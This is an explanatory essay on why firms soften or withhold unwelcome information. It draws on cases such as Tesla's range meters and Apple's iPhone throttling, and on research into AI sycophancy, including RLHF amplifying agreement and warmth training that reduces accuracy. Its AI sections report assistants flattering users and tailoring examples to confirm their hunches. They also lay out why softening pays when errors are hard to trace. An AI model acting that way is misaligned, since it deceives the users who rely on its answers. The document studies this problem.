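# Market pressure against unwelcome candor in consumer products and AI assistants

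## What unwelcome candor is and how products soften it

Companies often hold accurate information that some of their customers would rather not see, and they sometimes change a product to accommodate those customers. In April 2025, Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, described one such change during the launch of a memory feature that let a chatbot keep notes on each user. The team had planned to let people see and edit their profiles, but hid the profiles after users objected to lines such as "Has narcissistic tendencies" ("No I do not!"). Simon Willison, a software developer who reposted the remark, took it to be about Microsoft's Bing, while The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a sycophant because users couldn't handle the truth about themselves* named the product as ChatGPT.

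Unwelcome candor is accurate information, relevant to a person's decisions, that the person or another customer of the firm would rather not have shown. An example is a bathroom scale that reads three kilos higher after a holiday. The reading is useful, but it also hurts, because people take pleasure or pain in their beliefs apart from any use they make of them, which economists call belief utility. Parakhin's example may not qualify as unwelcome candor, because the information must be accurate and a chatbot that guesses at personality from old conversations can guess wrong. Parakhin attributed the protests to sensitivity, but the user who wrote "No I do not!" may have been right.

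Softening keeps a message but makes it rosier, vaguer or less noticeable than the evidence supports. The signal bars on Android phones may be an example. Android has a setting that lets mobile carriers make a phone display an extra signal bar. Verizon and AT&T switched it on, according to Android Authority's *Android inflates your phone's signal strength, but for good reason (Updated)* (2025), and Google has said that most carriers require it. Google's benign explanation is that a phone on the older four-bar scale could show zero bars and still have service, so its owner might not try to call in an emergency. Phone makers and carriers have never agreed on what a bar means, so it is hard to prove that any display shows one too many. The exact measurement is still available several taps deep in the settings. An owner who sees four bars but cannot load a page may eventually blame the phone.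 The chance of that kind of discovery, called traceability, is one of the things that can limit softening.

Withholding means not showing accurate information that the firm holds. YouTube (2021) announced in November that viewers would no longer see a video's dislike count. The dislike button stayed, and creators could still see their own exact counts. YouTube acknowledged that some viewers had used the count to decide what to watch. Creators, especially those with small or new channels, had complained of campaigns to drive up their dislikes. This is third-party pressure, meaning an objection from someone other than the reader of the information. The example is imperfect because a count inflated by a campaign is a poor guide to what ordinary viewers thought, but YouTube also hid the counts that no campaign had affected.

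### What does not count

A doctor can break a diagnosis gently without changing it. A kinder tone softens candor only if it changes what readers believe or would decide. In AI models, though, tone and content are hard to separate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote real chatbot answers in a warmer style while trying to preserve their content, then trained five language models on the result. Across four tests covering general facts, medical knowledge, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness and to 11 points when the user volunteered a mistaken belief.

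The team trained three of the models on answers rewritten in a cold, clipped style to check whether any retraining would do the same damage. Those models did about as well as the originals, and in some cases better. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. A company that wants only a friendlier voice may therefore get softer content too, and its usual tests may not detect this.

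Removing information is sometimes justified. In January 2025 Apple suspended AI-written summaries of news alerts after one falsely stated that Luigi Mangione, the suspect in the killing of an insurance executive, had shot himself. BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* (2025) describes the pressure from publishers that preceded the decision, including a complaint from the BBC itself. The publishers objected because the information was wrong, so outside pressure alone does not show that a firm has withheld anything. A year later Google removed its AI summaries for two searches about the normal range of liver tests. Gizmodo's *Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews* (2026) reported that the move followed an investigation by The Guardian, which had found some of the feature's health information misleading.

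A firm that hides its own faults is doing something different from sparing customers news they don't want to hear. Volkswagen installed software in diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only while the test ran. According to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, a summary by the US environmental regulator, the EPA, about 590,000 vehicles were involved, and in normal driving they emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard. Volkswagen deceived regulators and buyers for its own benefit, and it would have had the same reason to do so if every buyer had wanted the real figures. The distinction is less clear when the same fact embarrasses the maker and upsets the owner, as short battery life does.

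### Motives, and how well anyone can know them

When a company softens or removes information, four motives are worth checking:

- The user's dislike. The person reading the information finds it painful or irritating, and the firm fears complaints, poor ratings or lost business.
- Third-party pressure. Someone else the firm depends on objects, as YouTube's creators did.
- The firm's own liability or costs. The information could lead to refunds, lawsuits or a flood of support calls.
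- Real doubt about accuracy. The firm thinks the information is wrong, or too unreliable to be worth showing.

A company can have several reasons at once for removing a figure, and they look alike from the outside because each can lead to the same removal. What the company does next is sometimes a better clue. If it removed the figure for being inaccurate, it has a reason to fix it and bring it back, just as Apple promised improved news summaries in a later software update. It has no such reason if it removed the figure because people disliked it.

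The strongest evidence of a company's motive is an on-the-record statement from the company or from a named person who was in a position to know. Journalists' reports citing unnamed insiders are weaker. The weakest evidence is timing, where customers complained, the information disappeared, and observers inferred that the complaints led to its removal.

In December 2016, buyers of the new MacBook Pro were complaining that the battery ran out well short of the advertised ten hours, in some cases after three. Apple then released an update that removed the "time remaining" estimate from the battery menu and left only the percentage of charge. Apple said on the record, in comments relayed by MacRumors (2016), that the percentage was accurate but the time estimate could not keep up with what people were doing on the machine. AppleInsider's *Apple not finding any material battery problems in MacBook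 Pro*, without naming its source, reported that the complaints were part of the reason but that Apple was not trying to hide the problem. The Next Web (2016) presented the removal as an effort to curb criticism, based mainly on its timing.

The best documented motive is doubt about the estimates' accuracy, a doubt that has independent support. The Eclectic Light Company's *Last Week on my Mac* (2016) judged them as unreliable as those on much older laptops and called the removal "the honest thing". It also noted that many users were annoyed and said they would rather have an inaccurate forecast than none, which counts against the idea that Apple was sparing its customers' feelings. Self-interest is harder to rule out. MacRumors pointed out that some battery tests that did not rely on the estimate had also found poor battery life, so a faulty indicator could not explain every complaint. Apple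 plainly gained by removing a number that contradicted its advertising, but self-interest as a motive remains an inference.

A high grade means that a motive is well documented, but it may still not be the true one. Companies prefer respectable explanations, such as "it was inaccurate." Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust, such as YouTube's concession that viewers had found the dislike count useful. Parakhin's account of the hidden profiles counts as on the record because it comes from a named executive whose own team made the decision, though it rests on a few informal posts. Every later case carries one of these grades.

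### How companies tune and choose an AI assistant

Training can make a chatbot soften its answers without anyone choosing a particular message to soften. The developer starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of good answers. Next, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, receives scores for them, and becomes more likely to produce the kinds that score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on people's ratings, usually through a second model, called the reward model, that has learned to predict those ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, and whether users like the answer among the things the company tries to reward. The weight given to each affects how the assistant behaves.

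Developers can also draw on user signals, which are data on what users like, such as thumbs-up clicks, choices between two answers, and return visits. Before a full release, they often run an A/B test, which gives different versions to random groups of users and compares what they do. Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes such tests, which measured user engagement with successive chatbot versions. In another Meta project, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which answers would get a heart emoji. They then tested three assistants on live users. The assistant that put the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the one that put no weight on them, but it did worse on the team's own scores for helpfulness and safety.

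Sycophancy is an AI model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. It can arise without anyone intending it, and people disagree about whether companies do. Goedecke argues in *Sycophancy is the first LLM "dark pattern"* that it is largely deliberate, because it helps companies retain users and do well in public rankings where users vote for the answer they prefer. Some readers replied that it just emerges from training.

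Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training makes a model more likely to agree with a user's mistaken belief. If the reward model scores answers that agree higher on average than answers that correct the user, even light training makes agreement more common. As a hypothetical example, if a model starts out agreeing 20% of the time and each agreeing answer scores exactly half a point above each correcting one, training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{0.5\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization. At $\beta = 1$ the model agrees about 29% of the time, and at $\beta = 4$ about 65%. A modest bias in the ratings can become a large one in the assistant, although a model that almost never agreed with the mistake before training will barely change.

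People's ratings favor agreeable answers less than the usual account of RLHF implies. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an automated grader to analyze three collections of human choices between chatbot answers. People picked the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and only 1.5 in the third, and the margin was often largest where agreement was appropriate. When users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the groups differed more. The margin in favor of agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two answers, but 3.4 among crowdworkers whom Anthropic had asked to choose the more helpful answer. Annotators from five countries, working on a project about diverse values, slightly preferred the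 less agreeable answer. Of these groups, the Chatbot Arena voters are probably the most similar to the ordinary users whose clicks companies collect.

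## Economic theory of when sellers tell customers unwelcome truths

Customers' dislikes shaped what firms told them through lost sales well before clicks and ratings did. Economists have long asked whether a seller with bad news will share it. Their best-known answer is that, under a few conditions, a seller gains nothing by hiding a flaw, because buyers treat silence as an admission of one.

### Why silence should count against the seller

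Grossman (1981) explained the argument with boxes of apples in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*. A box can hold from zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and is not allowed to lie, but can label the box vaguely or leave it unlabeled. Suppose the label reads "at least six apples." A buyer can work out that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer can conclude that a box with no label is empty.

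Economists call this unraveling because sellers disclose one after another, starting with the seller of the fullest box. Suppose a box is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100. If all sellers stay silent, buyers pay for an average box of 50, so the seller with 100 apples would gain by labeling the box. That lowers the average of the unlabeled boxes, so the seller with 99 gains by labeling too, and so on until only the empty box has no label.

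Grossman's proof works by contradiction. If a high-quality seller and a low-quality seller made the same statement, buyers would pay a price between the two values, and the high-quality seller could do better by disclosing the exact quality. Sellers of different quality must therefore make different statements, so buyers can infer a seller's quality from its statement. Grossman deliberately chose a hard case, a single seller whose buyers had never dealt with it before and never would again, so the result doesn't depend on competition or reputation.

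Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who holds several facts about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. Milgrom also pointed out that the argument weakens if the buyer cannot detect that the salesman is holding something back, or can take in only some of the facts. In the second case, the salesman reports the most favorable ones. A buyer who will listen to only three of ten facts hears the best three. A rational buyer will guess that the other seven are no better, but will not learn what they are.

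The argument relies on these premises:

- The seller cannot lie, because anyone can check the claim afterward at no cost.
- Telling the truth costs nothing beyond the lower price that a flaw deserves.
- Buyers know that the seller has the information.
- Buyers notice what is missing and assume the worst.
- Buyers agree on what counts as good news, and care about the facts only as a guide to what to buy.

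Customers who dislike the news itself violate the last premise by definition, and they undermine other premises too. Some of them leave when they hear the news, so candor loses the seller sales, and even a small loss stops the unraveling partway. If labeling a box cost as much as three apples, sellers with six or fewer would have no reason to do it. Buyers would value the unlabeled boxes at three apples on average, and a seller with six who paid for a label would also be left with three.

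Customers may also be less skeptical when the hidden fact is about them, as it often is with unwelcome candor. In Grossman's market the hidden fact concerns the seller's goods, so a buyer who assumes the worst punishes the seller by paying less. When a health app leaves out a poor score, assuming the worst hurts the user, who has a reason not to think about it. Hagenbach and Saucet (2022), in *Motivated Skepticism*, tested this by having people interpret vague messages about a number that was either their own rank on an IQ test or meaningless. People given messages about their rank drew the skeptical conclusion significantly less often when it implied that they had done badly. When it implied that they had done well, they were about as skeptical as people reading about a meaningless number, so they knew how to make the inference.

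People are not fully skeptical even about neutral facts. Jin, Luca and Martin's *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?* describes a laboratory game in which senders disclosed favorable information and withheld less favorable information. The senders' expectations of how receivers would react were accurate on average. The people a firm serves may also have opposed interests and disagree about what counts as good news. YouTube's viewers and creators, for example, wanted different things from the dislike count. Bond and Zeng (2018) found that silence can be the safest choice for senders who are unsure what their audience wants to hear.

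The ban on lying holds for measurements but not for judgments, because Grossman's result requires an event after the sale that reveals true quality, such as the buyer counting the apples. Where quality is hard to describe, a full warranty against breakdown can serve the same purpose, because it compensates the buyer whatever the quality turns out to be. Grossman acknowledged that no such event can test a promise that a product will "make the buyer happy." An assistant's opinion of someone's character can't be tested this way either.

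### When the news itself hurts

Some economists' formal models include the pleasure of holding a belief. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models people as holding whatever beliefs make them happiest on average over a lifetime, counting both what happens to them and what they expect to happen. A small optimistic bias typically brings a first-order gain from more pleasant anticipation and only a second-order loss from worse decisions.

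In a simplified version, a bias of size $b$ adds $gb$ in pleasure from anticipation and does $kb^2$ in harm through worse decisions. The harm grows with the square of the bias because a small departure from the best decision does little damage. The net benefit, $gb - kb^2$, is greatest at $b = g/(2k)$. This bias is above zero whenever anticipating good news gives any pleasure, and it shrinks as mistakes become more harmful. Brunnermeier and Parker cite evidence that people judge probabilities more accurately when they have more to lose, and that professionals such as weather forecasters judge them very accurately.

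Their model describes how minds work and doesn't include sellers. Still, a product that rounds its readings up could create the same small bias, and customers might prefer it without asking for a rosier number. The argument is weaker when a small error can have abrupt consequences. Overestimating a car's remaining range by five kilometers makes no difference on most trips, but it can leave the driver stranded.

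Kőszegi (2003) used belief utility to explain why patients often decline free information about their health and put off seeing a doctor about suspicious symptoms. In that model, a patient's fears come from expectations about future health, so even a free test can cause distress. Kőszegi's *Emotional agency* (2006) models an adviser who has the results and cares about the other person's feelings. If she can prove what she knows, she shares good news but pretends to be uninformed when the news is bad, unless pretending would lead the other person to make a very serious mistake.

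That pretense works because unraveling also requires buyers to know what information the seller has. Silence from such an adviser could mean bad news or no news. Most people are in this position with their apps and devices, with only a vague idea of what the maker could have told them. Users who never saw the chatbot profiles that Parakhin described had no particular reason to take their absence as an insult.

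The adviser's kindness can also backfire. When she cannot prove what she knows, she steers decisions toward what would make sense if the news were good. *Emotional agency* shows that straight advice would leave the other person better off on average, even in how they feel beforehand, because their hopes depend on how well the decisions will turn out. In Duraj and He's *Dynamic information preference and communication with diminishing sensitivity over news*, a well-meaning sender's messages can end up carrying no information. Gehle and von Siemens (2024) found that people can settle into poor communication even when bad news hurts only a little.

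### Two kinds of slant and what competition does to them

Economists disagree about whether competition makes newspapers more honest when readers may dislike what they report. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer assumed that readers enjoy seeing their beliefs confirmed and that newspapers can slant stories to suit them. In their model, when readers share a belief, competition lowers prices but does not reduce slant, because every newspaper slants its stories the same way. When readers disagree, rival newspapers divide the audience and move toward its extremes, though someone who read all of them could still piece together an unbiased account.

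*Media Bias and Reputation* (2006), by Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro, presents a model in which news outlets slant their reports even though readers want only the truth. Readers judge an unfamiliar source partly by whether its reports match what they already believe. Suppose a reader is 80% sure of something and thinks a new outlet is equally likely to be excellent, meaning always right, or worthless, meaning no better than a coin toss. If the outlet confirms the reader's view, the reader's estimate of the chance that it is excellent rises from 50% to about 62%. If the outlet contradicts that view, the estimate falls to about 29%, even if the report is true. An outlet that wants to look accurate therefore has an incentive to report what readers expect.

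Competition can help here, because a rival's report may expose the slant. Hörner and Onuchic (2026) note in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* that outlets in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model pander most when the audience has little access to other sources.

The two models differ because readers who pay for accuracy have a reason to cancel their subscription when they learn that a newspaper confirms their views, while readers who pay for confirmation do not. Many people are probably both kinds of customer, wanting the truth about their car's battery but encouragement about their poetry.

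### A break-even point for softening

Suppose that a candid message drives away 10% of users at once. A softened message drives away nobody at first, but 40% of the users who later trace the error to the product leave. If $t$ is traceability, the share of users who trace the error, softening loses $0.40t$ of all users. This is a smaller loss than candor's when $t$ is below 0.10/0.40 = 0.25. With 1,000 users, candor loses 100, while softening loses 40 if traceability is 0.10 and 200 if it is 0.50.

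An error is traced to an electric car's range meter only if the driver both notices it and blames the meter. Drivers find out within hours whether the promised distance was real, but they can blame a shortfall on cold weather, hills or their own hard acceleration. If 90% of drivers notice the shortfall and all of them blame the meter, traceability is 0.90, well above the break-even point, and softening is unprofitable. If only a quarter of those who notice blame the meter, traceability falls to 0.225 and softening is barely profitable. This makes the inflated range readings that Reuters reported in Tesla cars in 2023 less puzzling.

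Feedback on someone's character is far below the break-even point. A user whom an assistant has called a good listener has no way to measure whether that is true, and is unlikely to blame the assistant if a friendship later cools. If one user in five discovers the truth and one in ten of those blames the assistant, traceability is 0.02. The assistant then loses 0.8% of users by softening its feedback and 10% by being candid.

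Flattery may also make the errors it encourages harder to discover. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, modeled a perfectly rational user who tells a chatbot a hunch and gets back examples chosen to fit it. The user mistakes the examples for a fair sample of the world and grows more confident with each one, although they contain no new information about whether the hunch is right. That mistake is enough to produce the effect, even without vanity or wishful thinking.

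Batista and Griffiths tested the idea on 557 people, who had to discover the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Among people who received further examples from an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, 5.9% found it, compared with 29.5% of those who received random even numbers. The chatbot's choice of examples probably hindered people more than praise did, since 11.8% found the rule with a version told to validate them enthusiastically.

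Real conversations can go better than that. In the experiment behind *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), a chatbot that leaned toward people's initial views still made their behavior less polarized on average. Traceability for an assistant is also low but not zero, because some users recognize flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes many who believed that OpenAI had deliberately made ChatGPT agreeable to keep them engaged.

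The calculation so far ignores timing. Users who dislike candor leave immediately, while users who trace a softened message may leave months later. A short test can therefore mislead a company even if every measurement in it is correct. If the test runs long enough to catch only half of the later departures, the break-even point appears to be 0.10/0.20 = 0.50. If it catches only a quarter, the break-even point appears to be 1.00, and softening looks profitable unless users are certain to trace it.

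Who pays also matters. Suppose a rater earns its fees from the businesses it rates. It loses 10% of its clients if it publishes a candid rating, but only 5% if readers trace a softened one and complain, because those readers are not clients. The break-even probability of being traced is then 0.10/0.05 = 2. Since a probability cannot exceed 1, softening is always more profitable.

Competition can favor either candor or softening. If a rival makes users twice as likely to leave for any reason, the losses become 20% and 80%, and the break-even point stays at 0.25. If the rival mainly attracts people fleeing bad news, the losses might be 20% and 40%, and the break-even point doubles. A more accurate rival could lower the break-even point by giving disappointed users somewhere better to go, but this affects only users who discover the softening. These calculations leave out lawsuits, refunds and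 any customers who come because a firm is known for being blunt.

### Models of competing AI providers

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under certain conditions, competition among AI companies can keep their assistants honest even if none of the companies cares about honesty. Sycophancy probably violates those conditions. In the paper's model, each company has its own aims. For example, a drugmaker that offers a medical assistant may want doctors to prescribe its products. Each company commits in advance to how its assistant will converse. Users then compare the assistants, choose one, talk to it and make a decision.

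The main condition is that a weighted sum of the companies' interests comes close to matching each user's interests. If a user is getting worse advice than the companies could give, better advice would benefit the user and therefore at least one company. That company would offer the better advice and win the user. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025) established this for a single user, without requiring any one company to share the user's goals. Collina and colleagues later extended it to many users, provided that companies can tailor their assistants to each person. When everyone gets the same assistant, competition can fail completely, because a company may withhold useful information from all its users to avoid a result it dislikes for some of them.

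Flattery fits this model poorly. Users in the model care only about making good decisions, so they have no belief utility. If they enjoyed flattering beliefs, companies competing to please them might supply more flattery. The model also requires companies to be biased in different directions, so that their interests add up to the user's. If flattery brings users back to every assistant, all the companies share a bias toward it. Finally, users have to know which assistant serves them best, which is easier to judge for computer code than for advice about a marriage.

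Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, studied companies that buy answers from AI models, check them and resell them. Checking costs money and customers cannot see it, but a customer who receives a false answer leaves for good. Companies check only if future business is worth enough to them, and they check more as the share of customers with a lot at stake grows. This is reassuring for law and medicine, but customers in the model notice every false answer. If they noticed only some, the threat of losing them would be weaker.

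Companies also compete for the approval of people who rate answers, and theories about the effects of this conflict. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that no amount of preference data can eliminate sycophancy, because asking which of two answers is better rewards agreement as well as quality. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) treats sycophancy as the predictable choice of a system that has too simple a model of what people want and seeks reward from raters who favor agreement. Both arguments depend on how raters behave, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that this varies between groups. The causes are also unsettled, as Shapira and colleagues describe the earlier evidence that training amplifies sycophancy as mostly observational.

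Hörner and Onuchic showed that comparing answers can, in principle, reward truthful answers. In their model, a human judge sees answers from two chatbots, one that has the correct answer and one that is guessing. Each chatbot's only goal is to be chosen, and the judge's goal is to choose the one that isn't guessing. The judge has a rough idea of the answer and can rule out some replies as impossible.

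If the judge picks at random when both answers are plausible, the guessing chatbot does best by playing safe with an answer that most judges would find believable. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy. The remedy is for the judge to break ties in favor of the more surprising answer. A surprising answer is less likely to pass the plausibility check, but it is more likely to be picked if it passes, and this makes up for the added risk. The guessing chatbot then gains nothing by playing safe, and the informed chatbot does best by telling the truth.

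Even so, the judge is often wrong. Answers in the model range from −1 to 1, and the judge's rough idea can be off by up to $\varepsilon$ in either direction. The judge picks the informed chatbot with probability $1 - \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon^2/6$, which is about 67% when $\varepsilon = 1$ and 79% when $\varepsilon = 0.5$. No other way of questioning the two chatbots does better. Guesses also become more sycophantic when one chatbot starts with a better reputation, or when correct answers are usually unsurprising.

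This is the best of many possible outcomes in the model, including one where both chatbots talk nonsense and the judge chooses at random. It also requires a judge who wants the truth and has no stake in the answer. A person rating feedback on their own character is not that kind of judge, and the tie-breaking rule would require them to favor the less expected verdict, which may well be less flattering.

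### Four testable predictions

The theory leads to four predictions about real products:

1. Softening grows as traceability falls. Firms should be most accurate where an event soon checks them, such as a car running out of charge, and rosiest where nothing does. A firm that inflated easily checked readings but gave blunt opinions on matters nobody could verify would be evidence against this.
2. Softening grows as firms measure feedback over shorter periods. A company that judges a change by two weeks of clicks should soften more than one that follows the same users for a year. If longer tests never changed which version won, timing would not matter much.
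3. Softening grows when the person judged pays the judge. The same rater, looking at the same facts, should be milder when the fee comes from whoever receives the verdict, and harsher when it comes from someone who relies on the verdict.
4. Competition helps only where errors become visible, whether through a later event, an independent test or a rival's conflicting answer. More rivals should make range meters more accurate but do little for the accuracy of personal feedback, and they could make it more flattering. The prediction would fail if competition alone made feedback more candid where customers had no way to check it.

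## Battery wear and driving range

Tesla deliberately wrote software to exaggerate the driving range its cars displayed, according to Reuters' July 2023 investigation *Tesla created secret team to suppress thousands of driving range complaints*. Every long drive tests that number, so a range meter should be an unlikely place for softening. But the reported design fits the theory better than it first appears to, because the software exaggerated while the battery was fairly full and became more realistic as the driver came closer to running out.

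### Tesla's range meters

A person familiar with an early version of Tesla's range meter software told Reuters that the company had decided about a decade earlier, for marketing purposes, to show "rosy" projections of how far a car could go on a full battery. Once the charge fell below 50%, the meter switched to more realistic figures. The source said Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, gave the instruction, and that seeing a range of 350 or 400 miles on a newly bought car "makes you feel good."

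Suppose a car can travel 300 miles on a full battery and the meter overstates this by a sixth. It shows 350 miles at full charge and 175 at half charge, when the car has 150 miles left. As the software switches to realistic figures, the display loses an extra 25 miles, so the driver sees the number fall faster than the car travels. An owner who drives 40 miles a day and recharges every night would never see this correction. The source said that Tesla included a hidden buffer of about 15 miles after the display reached zero to avoid stranding drivers.

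The 50% switch, the marketing purpose and Musk's instruction come only from this one unnamed source. Tesla and Musk did not respond to detailed questions, and Reuters could not determine whether Tesla still used such software. When the car website Edmunds reported in 2021 that all five Teslas it had tested fell short of their advertised range, Tesla objected that the test ignored the buffer. Edmunds then drove six Teslas past zero and found no fixed buffer. Only two of the cars reached their advertised range. Tesla may have changed the design since the early version the source knew.

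Other measurements support the broader claim that the meters overstated range. Recurrent, a company that analyzes data from electric cars, collected readings from more than 8,000 Teslas in 2022 and 2023. The meters almost always showed more than 90% of the official range regardless of the weather, even though cold can drastically cut an electric car's range. A meter that multiplied the remaining charge by a fixed official rate would produce the same pattern, so Recurrent's data cannot confirm the 50% switch or the reason for it.

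Tesla's navigation system, which estimates range once the driver enters a destination, took temperature into account and was more realistic than the range meter on permanent display, though still somewhat optimistic. Recurrent also found that the meters in three cars from Ford, Chevrolet and Hyundai were more accurate than Tesla's, and that the Hyundai Kona's usually underestimated the remaining distance. Those companies were selling to buyers with the same worries about range, so the market did not force carmakers to overstate it.

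If the source is right, Tesla's interest in sales and its customers' pleasure in a big number both favored high range estimates, and the two motives are hard to separate. But the source described a marketing decision. Nobody has reported that drivers complained about an accurate meter and were then given a more optimistic one, which would be the clearest example of users' dislike causing the change. There is also no sign of third-party pressure, and real doubt about accuracy would be a reason to show a cautious figure. The evidence for the motive is therefore only as strong as one unnamed insider's account, although the evidence that the readings were too high is much stronger.

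A lawsuit against Musk suggests another way Tesla could have gained. Musk's lawyers argued that owners saw the meters only after buying their cars, so the meters could not have caused them to overpay. Judge Saris (2025), in *Watkins v. Musk*, found it plausible that inflated meter readings had covered up inflated advertising and so helped Tesla keep its prices high. Judges generally take the buyers' allegations as true at that stage of a case, so the ruling did not establish that Tesla had done this.

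### The canceled appointments

By 2022, owners who had expected more range were overwhelming Tesla's service centers. Several people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Tesla set up a "Diversion Team" in Las Vegas that summer to cancel as many range-related appointments as it could. Managers told the staff that each cancellation saved about $1,000. Some employees celebrated cancellations by striking a metal xylophone while coworkers applauded.

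The team received up to 2,000 cases a week, and Tesla expected it to close about 750. Advisers phoned each customer once, closed the case if nobody answered, and tried to finish any conversation within five minutes. One source said a change to Tesla's phone app stopped owners with range complaints from booking appointments.

Most of these cars probably did not need repair, so advisers were often correct when they said nothing was wrong. They also told customers that the official range was only a prediction and that batteries wear out. Other instructions are harder to defend. One source said advisers were told not to mention unrelated faults that a remote check turned up. In late 2022, according to another account from inside the operation, managers told advisers to stop running the checks on cars with range complaints, and advisers went on telling thousands of customers that their cars were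 fine. Reuters could not determine how long this continued or why Tesla later moved the range cases to an office in Utah.

The obvious motive here is the firm's own costs, and the evidence is better than for the meter because several insiders, all unnamed, described the team and its savings target. The closest thing to an on-the-record statement came from a Tesla service adviser's LinkedIn profile, which listed "Divert customers who do not require in person service" among the adviser's duties. That describes a general policy of avoiding unnecessary visits, which may be sensible, and does not mention range.

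### The fine and the lawsuits

The firmest official finding came from South Korea, where the Fair Trade Commission fined Tesla 2.852 billion won (about $2.1 million) in January 2023 for exaggerating range, charging performance and fuel savings in its advertising, as Lee reported in *Tesla Fined 2.8 Billion Won for Falsifying Driving Range*. Tesla had advertised that a Model 3 Long Range could travel more than 446.1 km on a charge. According to KED Global, it traveled 220.7 km in city driving at −6.7°C, just under half the advertised distance. The regulator required a public admission, and in June Musk and two local executives acknowledged "false/exaggerated advertising." The case concerned Tesla's Korean website and did not address the dashboard software.

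In the United States, the EPA approves the range on a new car's window sticker. After audits, it made Tesla lower the figures for six models by an average of 3% before the cars went on sale. Gregory Pannone, a retired auto-industry specialist, co-wrote a study of 21 brands that found a much larger gap on the highway, where cars fell short of their advertised range by an average of 12.5%. He told Reuters that three Tesla models had done worst, at 26%. Carmakers may run extra tests to support a higher figure than the EPA's standard formula gives, and Tesla did this for every model. Pannone said Tesla used the rules more aggressively than other manufacturers, but he did not call this cheating.

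Courts have mostly held American buyers who sued to the contracts they signed. Tesla's purchase agreement requires buyers to take disputes to a private arbitrator and bars group claims, unless they opt out by letter within 30 days. In March 2024 a federal judge in California applied those terms to two proposed class actions, as *Tesla Driving Range Lawsuit Sent to Arbitration* describes. The judge paused the litigation in case an arbitrator found that the agreement barred some of the remedies, according to Law360's *Porter et al v. Tesla, Inc*.

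The buyers in *Watkins v. Musk* tried to avoid the clause by suing Musk personally. In June 2025, Judge Saris ruled that Musk could invoke the clause too, and dismissed the claims against his trust because the court had no jurisdiction over the trust. In a second order that October, the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts kept the remaining claims on hold and refused to allow an early appeal. None of these courts decided whether the range figures were dishonest.

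Tesla also faces a class action in Australia, where people who bought a Model 3 or Model Y say it misled them over battery range, sudden unprompted braking and self-driving ability. *Tesla Australia Self-Driving Class Action Update* (Levine, 2025, last revised in August 2026) described the case as active, with no settlement and another hearing due in September 2026.

Tesla's range claims also drew the attention of US criminal investigators. O'Kane (2023) reported in *Tesla warns that a federal probe into whether it exaggerated the range* that Tesla disclosed Justice Department subpoenas in October 2023 covering the range of its vehicles, among other things. *Commitments and Contingencies*, the legal notes in Tesla's January 2026 annual report, does not list range among the topics of current inquiries. It states that, to Tesla's knowledge, no agency in an ongoing investigation has concluded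 that wrongdoing occurred. The list gives only examples, so the omission does not prove that the inquiry has ended.

Individual arbitration is usually private, and a win helps only the owner who brought the case. Tesla can therefore lose less from each driver who traces a wrong figure to the meter than it would if one driver's evidence helped thousands of others, so softening is cheaper than in the simple break-even example.

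### Slowed iPhones

A worn phone battery is harder to recognize than a short driving range. An aging lithium-ion battery is less able to deliver sudden bursts of current, and the phone can shut down if the processor draws too much at once. In January 2017 Apple released an iPhone update that prevented many of these shutdowns by limiting the processor's peak speed on phones with worn batteries. Apple said the following month that shutdowns had fallen sharply, but did not explain that the update had slowed some phones. Their owners could easily conclude that the phones were too old, when a new battery would have restored their speed.

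That December, one owner posted on Reddit that an iPhone 6s had become much faster after a battery replacement. John Poole, whose company makes the Geekbench speed test, then compared scores from many phones of the same model and found clusters of unusually slow ones that had appeared after the update. On December 20 Apple confirmed that it was slowing older iPhones. *Yes, Apple Is Slowing Down Your Old iPhone. Here’s Why* (Gray, 2017) quotes Apple's explanation that batteries are less able to supply peak current when they are cold, old or low on charge.

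Eight days later, Apple published a letter, *A Message to Our Customers about iPhone Batteries and Performance* (2017), in which it apologized and denied that it would ever degrade a product "to drive customer upgrades." It cut the price of an out-of-warranty battery replacement from $79 to $29 and promised software that would show the battery's condition, as McMillan (2017) reported in *Apple Apologizes for Handling of iPhone Battery Issue*. In March 2018, Apple released the Battery Health screen, which showed how much charge the battery could hold compared with a new one and whether the phone was limiting its speed. Owners could also use it to turn the limit off.

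The penalties took longer:

- In October 2018 Italy's competition authority fined Apple €10 million. It concluded that the company had pushed owners to install updates that slowed their phones without warning them properly, which hastened the purchase of new ones.
- In February 2020 France's consumer-protection agency fined Apple €25 million for failing to tell owners that the updates could slow their phones.
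- In March 2020 Apple agreed to pay between $310 million and $500 million to settle a US class action.
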